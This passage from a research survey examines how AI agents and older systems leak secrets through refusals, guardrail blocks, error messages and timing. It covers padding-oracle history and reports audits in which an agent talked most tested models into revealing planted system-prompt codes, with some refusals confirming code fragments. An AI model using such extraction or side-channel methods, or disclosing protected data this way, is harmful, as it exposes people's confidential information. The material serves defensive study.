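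The close fit is weaker evidence about agents than it looks. In these experiments, T was usually whether an attack had worked, which the MBZUAI researchers judged from the model's own reply. An attack that rarely worked would tend to show both a low leak and a high query count, so some of the relationship may come from how the two were defined. The leak was also an estimate from a trained neural network. None of the attacks tried to infer a yes-or-no fact from an agent's errors. The researchers note that response times, caching and guardrails could add to or reduce the leak in ways the study did not capture.

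Kaneko and Baldwin also found that making the models' word choice less random reduced the leak and made attacks slower. More varied output probably gave the attacker more chances to see something useful, which is roughly Kaneko and Baldwin's explanation. Randomness protected the secret in the sick-leave example because it weakened the link between the secret and the refusal. Increasing a model's randomness is therefore not a dependable way to hide a secret.

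### Withholding answers at random

A defender needs a limit on how much an attacker can learn over any number of queries. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines such a limit, after distinguishing two kinds of attacker. A security adversary succeeds by making the system produce a specific forbidden output, and anyone can check whether it did. Evertz and colleagues' test for a planted secret string assumes this kind of attacker. An inferential adversary, such as the employee who compares refusals, succeeds by becoming more confident of a forbidden conclusion, even if each reply is acceptable by itself.

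Glukhov and colleagues measure an inferential adversary's gain by adapting mutual information. For a forbidden conclusion, they compute

P(after) × log [ P(after) / P(before) ]

The total includes only forbidden conclusions. If the policy protects the fact that somebody is on sick leave, an employee's becoming sure that the colleague is well adds nothing. Multiplying by the final probability also stops very small probabilities from dominating. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores a hundred times as much.

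Glukhov and colleagues say a system achieves information censorship if the expected value of this leak stays below a chosen limit. The limit must hold for any set of questions up to a fixed number, and for every attacker whose starting beliefs belong to a specified collection. Checking every combination of questions is impractical, so they also prove that if each reply leaks at most b, then k replies leak at most k × b, plus a term for any dependence between the replies. That term is zero if the replies are deterministic or independent once the truth is fixed.

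Unlike query auditing, a limit on how much each reply can leak doesn't require a record of earlier questions, so it works even if the attacker spreads the questions over separate conversations. But the limit has to be very tight, because keeping the total within 0.1 bits over 100 questions allows only 0.001 bits per reply.

Glukhov and colleagues propose meeting the limit by withholding answers at random. The system returns the model's reply with probability t, and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty message. If L is the largest expected leak from any single uncensored reply, then

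t = b / L

or t = 1 if L is already below the limit. As with a simulatable auditor, the decision to withhold doesn't depend on the secret, so an empty message reveals nothing. The assistant that refuses 40% of the time only for sick colleagues also leaves the outcome to chance, but there the secret sets the odds.

L has to cover everything in the reply, including text that seems unrelated to the secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that harmless outputs carried some information about a secret the model had correctly refused to reveal.

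If an empty message is useless to honest users, the system's usefulness to them falls to t times what it was. Suppose the worst reply would leak 0.5 bits. With a limit of 0.05 bits, the system answers one question in ten, and with the limit of 0.001 bits, it answers one in 500. Few operators would deploy such an assistant, so the mechanism is more useful for showing that the guarantee is possible than as a practical design.

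Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any mechanism meeting the limit restricts what an honest user can learn from a reply. The user can learn at most the sum of three amounts: the limit, the part of the user's question that the secret would not settle, and information that makes an attacker more confident of a permitted conclusion. A manager who needs to know whether the colleague is on leave is asking about the secret itself, so the second amount is zero. A low limit then leaves little room for a useful "yes".

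That result concerns a system that censors everyone in the same way. An agent with reliable permission checks can give the manager a full answer and apply the limit only to people without permission. The trade-off remains for those people because many of their questions are legitimate but touch on protected information.

*SNEAK* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in current models. Each model had to write a message to help an ally identify a secret without revealing it to an adversary. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the adversary more. Several models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout, were almost as useful to the ally as the test allowed but leaked heavily. No model consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage. This suggests that models are not yet good at choosing what to leave out, but it doesn't test the theorem, because better models might do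 better.

### When the attacker's knowledge is unknown

All of these figures depend on what the attacker believed beforehand, which the defender usually has to guess. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) illustrates this with a login check for a password that can only be A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has told the attacker that it is A, so the attacker gives A a 98% chance and the others 1% each. If the attacker tries A and the login succeeds, the attacker has learned very little.

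If the password is really C, the login fails, and the attacker now gives B and C a 50% chance each. The attacker's uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so subtracting the remaining uncertainty from the initial uncertainty gives a negative leak, even though the attacker is closer to the truth. Clarkson and colleagues therefore measure how far the attacker's beliefs are from the correct answer. That distance falls from 6.6 bits to 1, so a single failed login leaks 5.6 bits.

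A defender who doesn't know the attacker's beliefs can calculate the worst case, called the capacity, which is the largest average leak over all possible starting probabilities. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) studies this measure. For the assistant that refuses 40% of the time for sick colleagues and never for healthy ones, the capacity is about 0.25 bits, barely above the 0.24 at even odds. So for a single yes-or-no fact, the worst case need not be much higher than the leak at even odds.

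The attacker's other knowledge is harder to deal with. Alvim and colleagues cite a result by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork that an attacker with the right prior knowledge can use any useful database to learn something about an individual. Suppose the staff assistant tells anyone who asks how many people in a department are on sick leave. The number alone identifies nobody, but an employee who already knows whether everyone except one colleague is on sick leave can work out whether that colleague is too.

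Alvim and colleagues prove that capacity also limits such indirect leaks, whatever the attacker knows about how the facts are connected. This limit applies to the number of bits leaked, but the harm they do depends on what the attacker already knows. If a reply leaks 1 bit about which of 1,024 employees made a complaint, an attacker with no other information still has about 512 candidates. An attacker who has already narrowed it down to two people may need only that 1 bit to identify the right person.

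Information censorship has the same difficulty, because its guarantee covers only attackers whose beliefs the defender included in the collection. An employee who has overheard a conversation about the complaint may hold beliefs outside that collection. The defender can include more possible beliefs, but this can only raise the worst-case leak L, and a higher L means the system must withhold more answers from everyone.

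## What the history of older computer systems shows

An attack published in 1998 could decrypt web connections by using a server's yes-or-no replies, each of which leaked almost nothing by itself. Engineers have been fixing that leak and similar ones ever since.

### Two errors about padding

Transport Layer Security (TLS), originally called SSL, is the protocol that encrypts web connections. In older versions, the browser could choose a secret and send it to the server encrypted with RSA, which lets anyone encrypt but only the holder of the private key decrypt. RSA works on blocks of a fixed size, so a standard called PKCS #1 required the browser to pad the secret with two fixed bytes, random filler and a zero. After decrypting, the server checked this format and returned an error if it was wrong. Otherwise, it continued with the connection.

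Bleichenbacher showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* that this difference was enough to decrypt a recorded message without the private key. Each altered message that the server accepted narrowed the range in which the secret could lie. With a typical key, only about one random message in 360,000 would pass the check, so an early reply leaked about 0.00005 bits on average. But an acceptance revealed much more, including which messages to try next. In tests against a simulated server, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million messages.

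The SSL standard did not clearly specify which alert to send for which error, and implementations differed. Bleichenbacher reports that a colleague, Hal Finney, checked three servers. One verified only the padding format. Another made all the right checks but returned different alerts depending on which check failed. Only the third leaked no information through its alerts.

The designers of TLS kept the old padding for compatibility and tried to hide the result of the padding check. From 1999, a server that found bad padding was supposed to make up a random secret and continue. The connection then failed one step later, with the same alert that any sender who did not know the secret would get. Schinzel (2015), in an *RFC Errata* correction to an official summary of attacks on TLS, notes that this repair closed the leak in the error messages but opened a possible one in timing. The server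 took slightly longer when the padding was bad, because only then did it generate a random value. TLS 1.0 also did not specify what a server should do about a wrong version number inside the decrypted message, and other researchers used this gap to build a new oracle.

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) described a flaw in CBC, a method many connections used to encrypt data. CBC needs padding to fill its last block. TLS 1.0 had one alert for bad padding and another for a failed integrity check, which tests whether anyone has altered the message. An attacker who could tell the two alerts apart could recover the text using about 128 replies per byte.

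This was hard in practice because a TLS server ended the session at the first error and encrypted its alerts, so an eavesdropper could not read them. The version of the protocol for mobile phones, however, sent its alerts unencrypted and usually kept the session open. Brice Canvel and colleagues soon got around both obstacles in ordinary TLS. The widely used OpenSSL library skipped the integrity check when the padding was bad, so its error arrived sooner and could be identified by timing. Email programs of the time reconnected automatically and sent the same password again, so the attack could continue across sessions.

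Moeller (2001), in *TLS insecurity (attack on CBC)*, had already warned the standard's working group about the two alerts. TLS 1.1 moved to a single alert, but part of its original text only called this "preferable" and still allowed the separate padding alert. Hoenes (2006), in *RFC Errata*, submitted a correction saying that servers must not send the padding alert at all, and the standards body confirmed it in 2009.

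Vaudenay had instead proposed checking a message's authenticity before its padding. The server would then reject a forged message without checking its padding, so there would be no padding result to hide. Checking an employee's permission before looking for the record follows the same idea. TLS kept the original order, so every implementer had to hide the result of the padding check.

### The same difference in the timing

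Canvel's attack had shown that sending the same alert for padding and integrity errors was not enough, so TLS 1.1 and 1.2 also required servers to take about the same time whether or not the padding was valid. To do this, the server had to run the integrity check even on a badly padded message. Because bad padding leaves the server unable to tell where the message ends, the standard called for it to assume there was no padding. The check then covered a slightly different amount of data. This left "a small timing channel", which the standard described as too small to exploit.

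In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson exploited a timing difference of a few hundred processor cycles, well under a microsecond. The attacker had to average measurements over many connections to distinguish the difference from network noise. Against OpenSSL, from a machine on the same local network, recovering one block of text took about 8 million sessions, or about 500,000 if the text used the restricted alphabet common in web cookies. They estimated that an attacker with malware in the victim's browser to start the connections would need about 8,000 sessions for each byte of a cookie. Every open-source implementation they examined was vulnerable to the attack, a variant of it or an older attack.

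Two years earlier, Paterson had co-written a proof that this way of encrypting was secure. The proof was correct, but it assumed that an attacker could not tell why a decryption had failed, and the software didn't meet that assumption. Another group had independently noticed the same timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

AlFardan and Paterson did not consider the attack in that form a significant danger to ordinary users, because it needed a determined attacker close to the server. They considered adding random delays to the server's replies but rejected the idea, since an attacker can average out the delays by taking more samples. The major libraries instead rewrote their code to remove the timing difference. This is delicate work, and OpenSSL's rewrite introduced a new flaw that made the server send different alerts again.

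That flaw prompted *Scalable Scanning and Automatic Classification of TLS Padding Oracle Vulnerabilities* (Merget, Somorovsky and colleagues, 2019), a search for similar mistakes across the internet. The researchers sent 25 kinds of malformed message to servers and found that 1.83% of the million most popular websites reacted differently depending on the padding or the integrity check. They counted a site only if it behaved identically in three separate scans, so the true figure was probably higher. The vulnerable sites fell into 93 distinct patterns of behaviour, many of which could be detected without precise timing. For instance, an eavesdropper could see, without decrypting anything, that some servers sent a different number of alerts or closed the connection cleanly in one case and abruptly in another.

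### An old flaw in new software

By 2017, Bleichenbacher's attack was 19 years old and the countermeasures had been in the standard for 18 years. *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young, 2018) reports a scan of the same list of a million sites, which found 27,965 vulnerable hosts, or 2.8%. Among the top 100 sites, 27 were vulnerable, including Facebook and PayPal. The researchers call all of these figures rough estimates, which both overcount and undercount. The overall rate was low because OpenSSL, the most common library, implemented the countermeasures correctly. The rate among the largest sites was higher because many of them used vulnerable equipment from one company, F5.

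Most of the affected products made variations of the 1998 mistake. Some always sent the same alert but sent it twice when the padding was bad. Others either reset the connection or let it time out, depending on the padding. In some products, the difference appeared only when the client stopped halfway through the opening exchange.

Facebook's servers ran a modified version of OpenSSL, and one of the company's own changes contained the flaw. The researchers proved this by signing a message with the private key of Facebook's certificate. Facebook released a fix within a week, but it covered only the normal sequence of messages. Facebook needed a second fix because, when a client left out the later messages, the server still waited for them if the padding was good but closed the connection after certain padding errors.

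Several WhatsApp subdomains had the flaw, and they used a certificate that was also valid for the main website, which did not have it. Böck and colleagues believe that an attacker could have impersonated the main site by attacking the subdomains in parallel, though they did not try this. Cisco had stopped supporting one of the affected products years earlier and declined to fix it, although cisco.com behaved exactly as that product did.

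A server that passed the scan might still have leaked information through timing, which the scan didn't measure. Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, attacked several implementations using only their decryption times. *The Marvin Attack*, a page about this work by the software company Red Hat, lists dozens of affected libraries, with a Java fix as recent as April 2025. It names only two libraries that had the old mode and passed Red Hat's tests. The tests could detect differences of a few processor cycles from several kilometres away. Red Hat concludes that a smaller difference only means the attacker needs more measurements.

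In the GnuTLS library, one leak came from code that chose which error message to print if debugging was switched on. Outsiders never saw the message, but the time the server took to choose it varied with the error. An agent's operator could create the same problem by sending users one fixed reply and writing the real cause to a private log, if some causes take longer to log than others.

The latest version of the protocol, TLS 1.3, ended the series of repairs by removing both the RSA exchange and the CBC modes. Removing the RSA exchange, at least, was practical because few connections still used it. The network company Cloudflare told Böck and colleagues that the share was only about 1% of its connections. But operators can leave the old modes switched on alongside TLS 1.3, and where they do, the leak remains.

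### Login, sign-up and reset pages

An attacker needs thousands of replies from a cryptographic oracle to recover one secret, but a login page that gives different errors for an unknown user and a wrong password reveals in a single reply whether an account exists. On a clinic's website or a dating site, a user may want to keep even that secret.

The standard fix is to use the same message for both failures. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, recommends this in its *Authentication Cheat Sheet*. OWASP also acknowledges that generic messages can confuse legitimate users, and says the choice depends partly on how sensitive the application is.

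Sign-up and password-reset pages can also reveal which accounts exist, so a common objection is that the repair is pointless. It is indeed pointless for public usernames, because anyone who tries to register a name will find out whether it is taken. But if accounts are identified by email address, the site can send the answer to the mailbox. Both pages then tell everybody to check their email, and only the owner of the address learns whether an account already existed. The drawback is that somebody who mistypes an address will wait for a message that never comes.

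The fix also has to cover the whole page, not only the message. In 2015, the security researcher Troy Hunt examined the password reset page of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. It showed the same neutral message whether or not the email address entered belonged to a member. However, the box for entering an address stayed on the page in one case and disappeared in the other, so anyone could find out whether a given address was registered.

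OpenSSH, the program most administrators use to log in to remote servers, has had the timing version of this problem. Checking a password takes time, so for unknown users the program checked the password against a dummy. But the dummy used a different scrambling method from the one many real accounts used, and with long passwords the difference in response time was measurable. The developers fixed this in 2016. Two years later, researchers noticed a second leak, which also had to be fixed. The program reacted differently to certain malformed requests depending on whether the user existed, because it rejected unknown users before it had finished reading the request.

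### Records that already exist

Databases can leak information through the rule that no two records may have the same identifier. The problem was acute in military databases of the 1980s, because people with different security clearances shared the same tables. Each row had a classification, and users saw only the rows their clearance allowed.

Suppose a database table lists voyages by number, and voyage 40 is a secret shipment of missiles. The database hides this row from a clerk without clearance, who then tries to add a voyage 40 that carries food. If the database reports that the record already exists, the clerk learns that there is a secret voyage 40. If it overwrites the existing row instead, the clerk learns nothing, but the database loses the record of the missile shipment.

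Dorothy Denning, Teresa Lunt and colleagues designed a secure database called SeaView to keep both rows. It treats the classification as part of the identifier, so "voyage 40, unclassified" and "voyage 40, secret" can exist side by side. This is called polyinstantiation. The clerk's request succeeds whether or not a secret voyage exists, so the clerk can't tell from the result if there is one.

The drawback is that an officer with clearance now sees two rows for voyage 40 and can't tell from the table whether the unclassified one is a deliberate cover story, an honest mistake or a different voyage. Polyinstantiation also resembles the lying censor, because people without clearance may act on the false row. A refusal leaks a secret only when the existing row is secret, however. If the officer tries to add a secret voyage under a number the clerk has already used, the database can safely report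 the conflict, since the officer is allowed to see the clerk's row anyway.

Another repair is to give each clearance level its own range of numbers, so that the number a clerk chooses can never match a secret one. This avoids the double rows, but it works only if the organization assigns the identifiers, which it cannot do for people's names or vehicle registration numbers.

Ordinary databases still have the original leak. PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, can hide rows from users who lack permission. According to its documentation, checks for duplicate identifiers ignore these permissions to keep the data consistent, and designers must take care to avoid leaks through them. An "already exists" error can therefore reveal that a hidden row exists, even when the developer has set up the permissions correctly.

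### "Not found" for private resources

Web servers return status code 404 for a page that doesn't exist and 403 for a page the visitor may not see. If the server checks whether a page exists before checking permission, a 403 leaks the page's existence. The HTTP standard therefore allows a server to hide a forbidden page's existence by returning 404 instead.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, hides the existence of private repositories from people who lack access. According to its API documentation, a request without proper authentication gets a 404 ("Not Found") response instead of a 403 ("Forbidden"), to avoid confirming that the repository exists. This can mislead authorized users whose credentials have expired, who may look for a spelling mistake instead. GitHub's troubleshooting guide advises developers to check their authentication if they get a 404 for something they know exists.

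Amazon's S3 storage service achieves the same uniformity with a 403 ("forbidden") instead of a 404 ("not found"). According to its documentation, someone who requests a missing file gets a 404 only if they have permission to list the contents of that storage area, and otherwise gets a 403. Someone with no permissions gets a 403 for every file, whether or not it exists. This is probably easier on authorized users, since "forbidden" points them towards their credentials. Either code hides whether a file exists, as long as the service returns the same one for missing files and for files the user isn't allowed to read.

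Identical error messages can still leak information through their timing. In 2022, the security company Aqua reported that npm, a registry of JavaScript packages owned by GitHub, returned the same 404 for private packages and for packages that did not exist, but took noticeably longer on average when the package existed. An attacker who learns a private package's name might publish a malicious public package under a similar name. GitHub replied that the registry's architecture prevented it from eliminating the timing difference.

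### How far the comparison with agents goes

An agent has most of the features that made these leaks hard to repair. It makes several checks in sequence, and a request that fails the first may be refused sooner than one that fails the third. Researchers have also inferred facts about encrypted conversations with language models from the timing and size of the packets. An agent may reach the same staff record through a search tool, a file tool and an email tool, each built by a different developer. If two of them return "not found" and the third returns "forbidden", the employee can learn from the third that the record exists, much as WhatsApp's subdomains exposed its main site. New tool servers appear constantly, and there is no particular reason to expect their developers to know the history of padding oracles better than the makers of network equipment did.

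The cryptographic attacks do not carry over to agents so easily. A padding check gives the same result for the same message every time, and the mathematics of the cipher lets an attacker combine thousands of results to recover a complete secret. No comparable formula connects a language model's refusals to the characters of a password in its system prompt. The model's replies also vary by chance. That variation may not be a reliable defense, since Lucky Thirteen averaged out noise through repetition, but repetition is much slower with an agent. At 1,000 requests a day, Bleichenbacher's attack would have taken between ten months and five and a half years.

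An operator can also notice so many requests. Red Hat points out that, even in the best case, its attack needs tens of thousands of connections for each decryption, which would show up in a server's logs. Many agents run under an account that identifies the user, so unusual volume is easier to trace than on a web server with anonymous users.

These limits matter much less for leaks that resemble account enumeration. An employee who wants to know whether a colleague has a sick-leave record needs only one bit of information, and may get it from one reply or a handful, too few to trigger a rate limit or stand out in a log. The model's randomness may also add no noise. The staff database underneath the agent is ordinary software that returns the same error for the same request as reliably as a login page does, and if the interface shows users the raw results of tool calls, the employee can read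 that error directly.

Agents run into errors during ordinary work and need the details to recover, which also makes leaks through error messages harder to fix. A TLS server, by contrast, loses little by treating every failed decryption as fatal and giving no explanation, because a genuine browser hardly ever causes one.

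## Experiments on refusals and blocks that confirm a secret

Researchers usually test whether a model reveals a secret by planting one, such as a code or a word in the system prompt, so they know exactly what the model was supposed to hide. In 2026, a few researchers looked at refusals and blocks in particular. Their evidence is still limited, and the only controlled experiment on whether refusals depend on a secret is reported in a short appendix to a much larger audit.

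### Asking for the code directly

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes an audit, called Nevan, of 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. Every model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and told the model never to reveal the code, never to confirm or deny a guess about it, and to refuse politely if asked for it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to talk each model into printing the code. Software between the agent and the model blanked out the code in every reply, so the agent learned only whether it had succeeded.

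The agent succeeded with 296 of the 363 models. Another 17 never gave a usable text reply, for instance because they produced only audio. Excluding those, the success rate was 86%. Many of the successful requests looked like ordinary editing work, such as translating or rewording the instructions, and the replies included the code with the rest of the instructions. The agent obtained 234 of the codes with a small set of techniques prepared in advance, and 59 more while working unattended for about five and a half hours.

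Extracting codes from the remaining models was much harder. The researcher steered the agent through roughly 2,700 more conversations and got only one more code. The 50 models that yielded no code include many of the newest, such as Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

All of these are direct leaks. A model failed the test if the complete code appeared in even one reply. Partial or indirect disclosure did not count, much as with the planted string that Evertz and colleagues used. A failure shows that the model put a user's request above its instructions at least once, but not how often it would do so, because the researchers did not repeat their attempts. A pass shows only that these particular attempts did not work. A model that never prints its code may still disclose something about it by the way it refuses.

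### Refusals that depended on a fragment

One of the models that held out was MiMo v2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues asked it to do the harmless task of copying a list of short random strings, and in some trials the list included a three-character fragment of the code. A model that treats the strings only as text to copy will copy every list, but one that compares them with the code it is guarding may refuse only the lists with the fragment, and that refusal confirms that the fragment is correct.

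The researchers ran 20 trials in each of three conditions: a control list without the fragment, the same list with the fragment added, and the same list with the fragment added but one capital letter changed to lower case. They repeated this with two other models. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Control list | With the fragment | With the altered fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
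| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the refusals in the middle column. If the fragment made no difference, only about one experiment in 600 would put all eight of MiMo's refusals in the fragment trials and none in the control. For DeepSeek's ten refusals, the figure is about one in 4,600. MiMo's three refusals of the altered fragment could be due to chance, which would put all three on that side about 12% of the time. The appendix text describes MiMo as readily copying the altered fragment, which it did in 17 of 20 trials.

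DeepSeek's result is probably the more convincing of the two. The researchers ran the repeated trials on MiMo after seeing how it behaved, and a pattern chosen for being striking often looks weaker when measured again. They tested DeepSeek only afterwards. DeepSeek's trials with the altered fragment are also a better control than the control list. The lists with the altered and unaltered fragments differ only in the case of one letter, so neither length nor an extra item can explain why the model refused one list half the time and never refused the other.

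The system prompt helps to explain this behaviour. It contained instructions to refuse requests for the code and never to confirm or deny a guess. These instructions conflict when a guess appears inside another task, because a model that refuses only the correct guess confirms it. The obvious auditor in the salary example has the same flaw.

MiMo's refusal rates, 40% and 0%, happen to match one of the invented cases for the staff assistant, so one reply would leak about 0.24 bits if a guess were equally likely to be right or wrong. But the researchers already knew the code and chose a correct fragment. An outsider's guess would usually be wrong, and most replies to wrong guesses would reveal very little.

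During the main audit, the agent also held 342 conversations with 12 models in which it tried copying tasks and looked for differences between refusals. No conversation produced the code. The audit counted only complete codes printed in a reply, so this result doesn't show how much the refusals themselves disclosed.

Twenty trials are enough to detect a large difference but not to measure it precisely. MiMo's true refusal rate with the fragment could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Gemini's zeros are also imprecise, because a model that refused one list in ten would have no refusals in 20 trials 12% of the time. The experiment therefore rules out a strong signal from Gemini but not a weak one.

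The experiment also used only one code and one fragment of it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues changed the request and kept the secret the same, whereas a strict test of noninterference would do the reverse. This leaves a small possibility that these two models would have refused the fragment even if it had not been part of the secret. DeepSeek copied the altered version, which makes that unlikely, but only a test with a second code could have ruled it out.

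A planted code makes an experiment easy to check, but it isn't much like the secrets an agent really holds. The researchers note that a model may guard a credit card number differently from a meaningless string, and they make no claim about secrets whose content matters. Their system prompt also put unusual stress on secrecy, forbidding disclosure through poems, riddles and translations as well as in plain words. This might make a model quicker to refuse than a typical company's instructions would. By comparison, the memory assistants in the MemArena benchmark hardly ever refused, so their refusals cannot reveal much on average.

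The experiment tested only the model's part of an agent, with no tools, retrieved documents or tool errors. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues present the result as a behaviour they observed, not as a systematic evaluation of side channels, and leave a full characterization to later work. Their logs were private at submission, and they plan to publish them once a journal accepts the paper. Until then, outsiders cannot check how they classified each reply.

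### Refusals that explain themselves

DeepSeek refused more often than MiMo, but it never mentioned the code or gave a reason. Some of MiMo's replies justified the refusal by stating that the list overlapped with a protected code, and others copied the list except for the fragment and pointed out the omission.

A single unexplained refusal from DeepSeek leaves some doubt about whether the fragment caused it. An explanation like MiMo's can remove that doubt in one reply if the explanation is true. Models sometimes give wrong reasons for what they do, but MiMo never refused the control list in this experiment, so its refusals produced no false alarms there.

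Counting refusals misses some of these differences. The researchers sorted replies into "comply" and "refuse", but did not explain in the appendix how they classified a reply that copied everything except the fragment. In another published reply, MiMo copied the whole list and then added an unprompted note that it could not comment on guesses about its code. This reply contains no refusal to copy, but it reveals that a code exists, which is an existence leak. The note did not indicate that anything in the list matched, and a user who saw it after every list would learn nothing more from it.

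In its explanations, MiMo also said that its instructions covered fragments of the code. The system prompt mentions guesses but never fragments, so the model had stretched the rule. An operator who read only the system prompt would have had trouble predicting which requests MiMo would refuse, and so what its refusals could reveal.

A refusal can even contain the secret itself, as it would if the staff assistant replied that it couldn't discuss a colleague's treatment for depression. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents that work with shared data, includes a secondary study of what models write once a protected value is already in their input. Nine configurations of models and software each faced 20 adversarial tasks five times. This gave 895 trials rather than 900 because the wrong model answered one of the tasks. The protected value reached the final answer in 52 trials, or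 about 6%, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted the value.

A test that scored every refusal as safe would therefore have missed just over half of the leaks. The 27 were counted out of all leaks rather than all refusals, so they don't show how risky a typical refusal is. Most of the leaks came from a few configurations, and three of the nine never leaked. The configurations also differed in their tools, the roles the software gave the models and the number of turns allowed, so the paper does not rank them.

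These 27 refusals leak the protected value directly, so a filter that searched each answer for that value could in principle catch them. The filter would miss a reply from MiMo that left out the user's fragment and explained why, because such a reply contains no part of the code but still reveals that the fragment belongs to it.

Explanations of refusals can also add up over a long conversation. In multi-turn experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked information in 11 of 12 conversations, even though they correctly identified and refused attempts to trick them. The leaks took three forms: the models gave out data directly when it was unclear whether the person asking was authorized to see it, confirmed data while explaining a refusal, or gave a series of refusals that together outlined what they were protecting.

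Longer conversations leaked more, but length alone did not seem to be the cause. The models still guarded the data as well after 300 turns of neutral conversation, but less well after 300 turns of persuasion, which contained about a fifth as much text. Persuasive messages mixed at random into neutral ones had no effect, which suggests that a coherent story mattered more than the number of attempts.

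The figure of 11 out of 12 is weaker evidence about explanations than it looks. It combines all three forms, including plain disclosure to someone who seemed to have authority, so it gives no separate rate for explanations. The sample is also very small, with only twelve conversations across three models. Deciding whether an explanation "confirms" a fact is also more subjective than checking whether a 16-character code appears in a reply.

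### A guardrail that never saw the secret

The refusals described so far came from models that could read the secret. Some operators also add a guardrail that checks each of the model's draft replies before the user sees it. In *Block Means Yes*, a poster presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Suto argues that such a guardrail can leak a secret even if it works correctly and its rules do not contain the secret.

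Suppose a guardrail blocks any reply from the staff assistant that mentions a medical condition. The guardrail has no access to the staff database or to a list of who is ill. An employee asks a general question about a colleague whose file the model has read. If the file mentions an illness, the draft reply may mention it too, in which case the guardrail blocks the reply. Otherwise, the reply goes through. The employee can infer from a block that the colleague probably has a medical condition, even though the guardrail worked as intended.

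Suto compares the guardrail to a padding oracle and describes each of its decisions as giving the attacker one bit about whichever property of the secret they choose to test. In practice, a decision will usually reveal less than one bit, because the model may word its draft differently each time and the guardrail may miss an illness or block something harmless.

The comparison with padding oracles is also loose. A TLS server checked the padding of any message the attacker sent, but an attacker can reach the guardrail only through the model, which has to write a draft that depends on the secret in the right way. If the model refuses to write such a draft, or writes one only sometimes, the attacker has a much less reliable oracle than the TLS server was.

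Suto's argument is logically sound, but the poster abstract gives no data. It doesn't name a guardrail or report a number of trials or an error rate, so it doesn't show how often real guardrails leak in this way or how many replies an attacker would need.

A block may still be easier to interpret than a model's refusal. Many blocks arrive as a fixed message or status code that a program can recognize, and a guardrail with fixed rules always treats the same draft the same way. Refusals vary in wording and sometimes include partial answers, as MiMo's did, so someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. But an unexplained block reveals less about its cause than MiMo's explained refusals did. For example, the medical rule might have reacted to a remark about the employee's own flu.

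A guardrail cannot leak a record in this way if it checks only the employee's request, before the model or any tool has opened the record.

### Models that ignore the secret

Gemini copied every list in the experiment. Twenty of its replies contained three characters of the code in the right order, but they disclosed nothing that the user could detect, because the user had supplied those characters and Gemini would have copied any others too. A filter that searched replies for pieces of the code would have flagged Gemini's replies and let DeepSeek's bare refusals through, even though only DeepSeek's behaviour depended on whether the fragment was correct.

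The same reasoning applies to a guardrail whose only input is the model's draft. If the draft doesn't depend on the secret, neither does the guardrail's decision. Such a guardrail can make an existing dependence on the secret easier to detect, but it cannot create one.

Gemini's replies do not show why it gave no signal. It may have failed to detect the match, or it may have detected it and treated copying the user's own text as harmless. A model that detected the match might behave differently in another task. A model could also avoid giving a signal by refusing to copy any list. As with the simulatable auditor, this would hurt honest users, who would never get their lists copied.

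Ignoring a secret also seems to be harder when the task leaves the model more freedom. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five frontier models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them to write a story. A second model read the story and picked the secret from two candidates correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The secret word never appeared in any story, but it influenced the topic, imagery and setting in all five models.

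The leak came from work that the models had permission to do, not from a refusal or block. At 79% accuracy, each story revealed about a quarter of a bit of information on which of the two words was the secret, roughly as much as one of MiMo's replies at even odds. The 50% baseline needed no measurement because it follows from having two candidates, whereas in the refusal experiment Zoppi Serpa and colleagues had to measure how often each model refused a harmless list.

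Copying a list requires almost no choices, so a secret can affect little except whether the model copies or refuses, while writing a story involves choices in every sentence. Most of what an agent writes probably falls in between, so the absence of any trace in Gemini's lists is weak evidence that a confidential file would leave no trace in its meeting summaries or email drafts.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of the system prompt, even if the prompt strongly tells the model to protect them, because a secret the model never received can't affect its answers. This works well for a database password, which the surrounding software can hold and use without showing it to the model. It is harder to do with a sick-leave record that the assistant must read to answer a manager's legitimate question. For important behaviour, they also recommend validating and filtering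 the model's output. This can stop a complete code from getting out, but Suto warns about this arrangement.

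## Experiments on filtered and sanitized outputs

Suppose the operator of the staff assistant adds a filter that removes the names of people on sick leave from every answer. An employee asks who works in accounts, notices that one colleague is missing from the list, and may infer that the colleague is on sick leave. The filter caused this leak, since the complete list would have revealed nothing about anyone's health.

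Suppose instead that the filter deletes only the words "sick leave". The assistant replies that the colleague's meetings have all moved to October and that a temp is covering the work. The employee can still guess why, but here the filter failed to stop a leak rather than causing one, since the unfiltered answer would have revealed more. A stricter filter may catch stray clues like these, but it doesn't help when the deletions themselves reveal the information.

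### Filters that block copied training text

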